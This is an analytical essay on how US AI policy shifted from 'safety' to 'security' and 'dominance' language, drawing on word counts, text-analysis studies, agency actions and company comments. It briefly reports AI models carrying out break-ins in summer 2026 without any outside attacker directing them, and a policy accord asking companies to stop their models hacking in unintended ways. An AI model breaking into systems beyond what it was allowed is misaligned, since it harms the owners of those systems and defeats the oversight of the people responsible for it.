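The Accord fits this explanation worst, because it calls on companies to monitor alignment and to stop their own models from hacking in "unintended ways". M-25-21 also fits poorly, since it still protects people from faulty government systems even when no enemy is involved. One could defend the explanation by counting domestic opponents as enemies, which would cover "woke AI", but an explanation that flexible would fit almost any policy.

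Critics disagree about whether the narrowing is harmful and who began it. The AI Now Institute feared that officials acting "under the banner of security" would approve systems after only piecemeal or superficial checks. The institute's report *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also blames part of the AI safety community. It argues that speculative talk of existential risk, combined with the idea of an arms race, has helped justify the rapid military use of AI systems. According to the report, these systems fall short of the standards for older dangerous technologies, such as nuclear systems. If the report is right, the narrowing started well before Trump's officials dropped the word "safety".

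Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more hopeful about some security measures. A government that makes its own developers limit what models can do in biology also makes other countries safer, even if it acts purely to protect itself. They expect worse results where the aim is to defeat a rival, because competition encourages governments to take less care and makes international agreements harder to reach.

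The break-ins by AI models in summer 2026, which no outside attacker had directed, come close to a test of all three explanations. An administration that only wanted less regulation, or that cared only about enemies, would have had little reason to respond, but the Trump administration responded with the Accord and the demand for reports. The relabeling explanation fits best, though it would have predicted a response in the language of security, whereas by December the White House was speaking of "model safety".

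### What word counts can show

Executive Order 14179 is short enough to count by hand. The count here covers whole words in the numbered sections, leaves out the order's own title, and does not treat "secure" as "security":

- "innovation": 2
- "security": 2
- "dominance": 1
- "safety": 0

Even this small count needs interpretation, since one of the two uses of "security" is in the national security adviser's job title.

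The word "safety" rarely appears in the Action Plan and does not appear in the framework for Congress. Yet the plan proposes a good deal of research on controlling AI while the framework proposes almost none, a difference that word counts alone would not show.

Researchers have tried to measure the meaning of policy documents as well as their words. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, analyzed 91 policy documents, counting sections of the Action Plan as separate documents. They sorted the documents into five subjects, including national security, civil and human rights, and "safety and security", and defined 31 narrower topics, such as incident reporting. They then split each document into overlapping 200-word passages and used a language model to score how closely any passage matched each definition, keeping the highest score.

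The 20 documents chosen as examples of "safety and security" averaged 54.7 for national security and 53.3 for safety. This overlap helps explain why officials could so easily exchange one vocabulary for the other. Carvão and colleagues classified the Action Plan's sections on interpretability and AI evaluation as industrial policy, and its sections on biosecurity and incident response as safety and security. Interpretability research is a large part of technical work on AI safety, so grouping it with factories and job training supports the relabeling explanation.

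The study acknowledges that its scores are a poor guide to what a document does, because they record that a topic is present, not whether a provision promotes or restricts it. Trump's order against state AI laws scored 52.5 for protecting people's physical and individual safety, and California's SB 53, the kind of law the order could be used against, scored 53.8. The order on "woke AI" is in the civil rights group with the Colorado law that the Justice Department opposed in court. The study also cannot measure the change from Biden to Trump, because the Biden order is not among its 91 documents.

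In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They calculated which words appeared in the same 15-word window as "safety" more often than chance would predict. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "stability" in the Chinese ones. In the American texts it was "robustness", followed by "reliability". Guo and Zhang concluded that American officials treat safety as an engineering property, meaning how well a system works under stress.

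That conclusion goes further than the American data support. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 of the windows, the number that a single occurrence would produce, so the finding may come from one passage that lists the words together. Guo and Zhang also combined texts from the Biden and Trump administrations, so their average could hide the change in language between the two. They caution that policy texts describe what governments intend to do, not necessarily what they do.

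A larger collection of texts would solve only some of these problems. Word counts can't show whether anyone obeyed a document, or whether its drafters chose a word out of conviction or to get it past the president's advisers. Answering those questions requires budgets, test results and interviews.

### Effects of the wording itself

The clearest signs that the wording itself had effects come from federal agencies. The EEOC withdrew guidance that the January 2025 review did not cover, and the Justice Department cited the sentence on dominance as its reason for challenging state laws.

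The change in language would most likely affect researchers' grant applications. After NIST changed its consortium agreement, an applicant had good reason to write "robustness" or "security" instead of "AI safety". It is unclear whether many did. Comparing the summaries of projects funded before and after March 2025 would help answer this, but new wording would not by itself show that the research had changed, because a scientist can retitle a proposal and run the same experiments.

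Companies adapted their language when writing to the government. In their March 2025 comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google described a "global AI competition", as Abiri notes. They were answering a request for ways to sustain American dominance, so their use of its terms is unsurprising. OpenAI apparently used different words for different readers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), which traced recurring phrases in the company's web articles and publications, found that "safety" was still a central term in mid-2025, in phrases such as "safety testing".

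Industry language had also begun to change before Trump returned to office. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives and other leading figures talk, describes a shift "from safety to action" with commercial and technological as well as political causes. Early signs of the shift include the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments added innovation to the agenda. Officials may have picked up some of their vocabulary from the industry, as well as influencing the industry's language.

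Cause and coincidence are just as hard to separate abroad. Britain renamed its institute three days after Vance's speech, but *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying claims about AI safety, attributes the name changes in Britain, the United States and the international summits to independent causes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that the British institute's mandate had shifted twice in 15 months, first from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns and then with the formal change of name. That suggests the new name confirmed a change already under way. The paper also says the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope, though the government had assigned at least some of the work on bias to other programs.

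The same paper reports that the United States withdrew from joint testing with its allies, and that the international network of institutes increasingly exists in name only as a result. Washington and London continued to cooperate, however, and jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.
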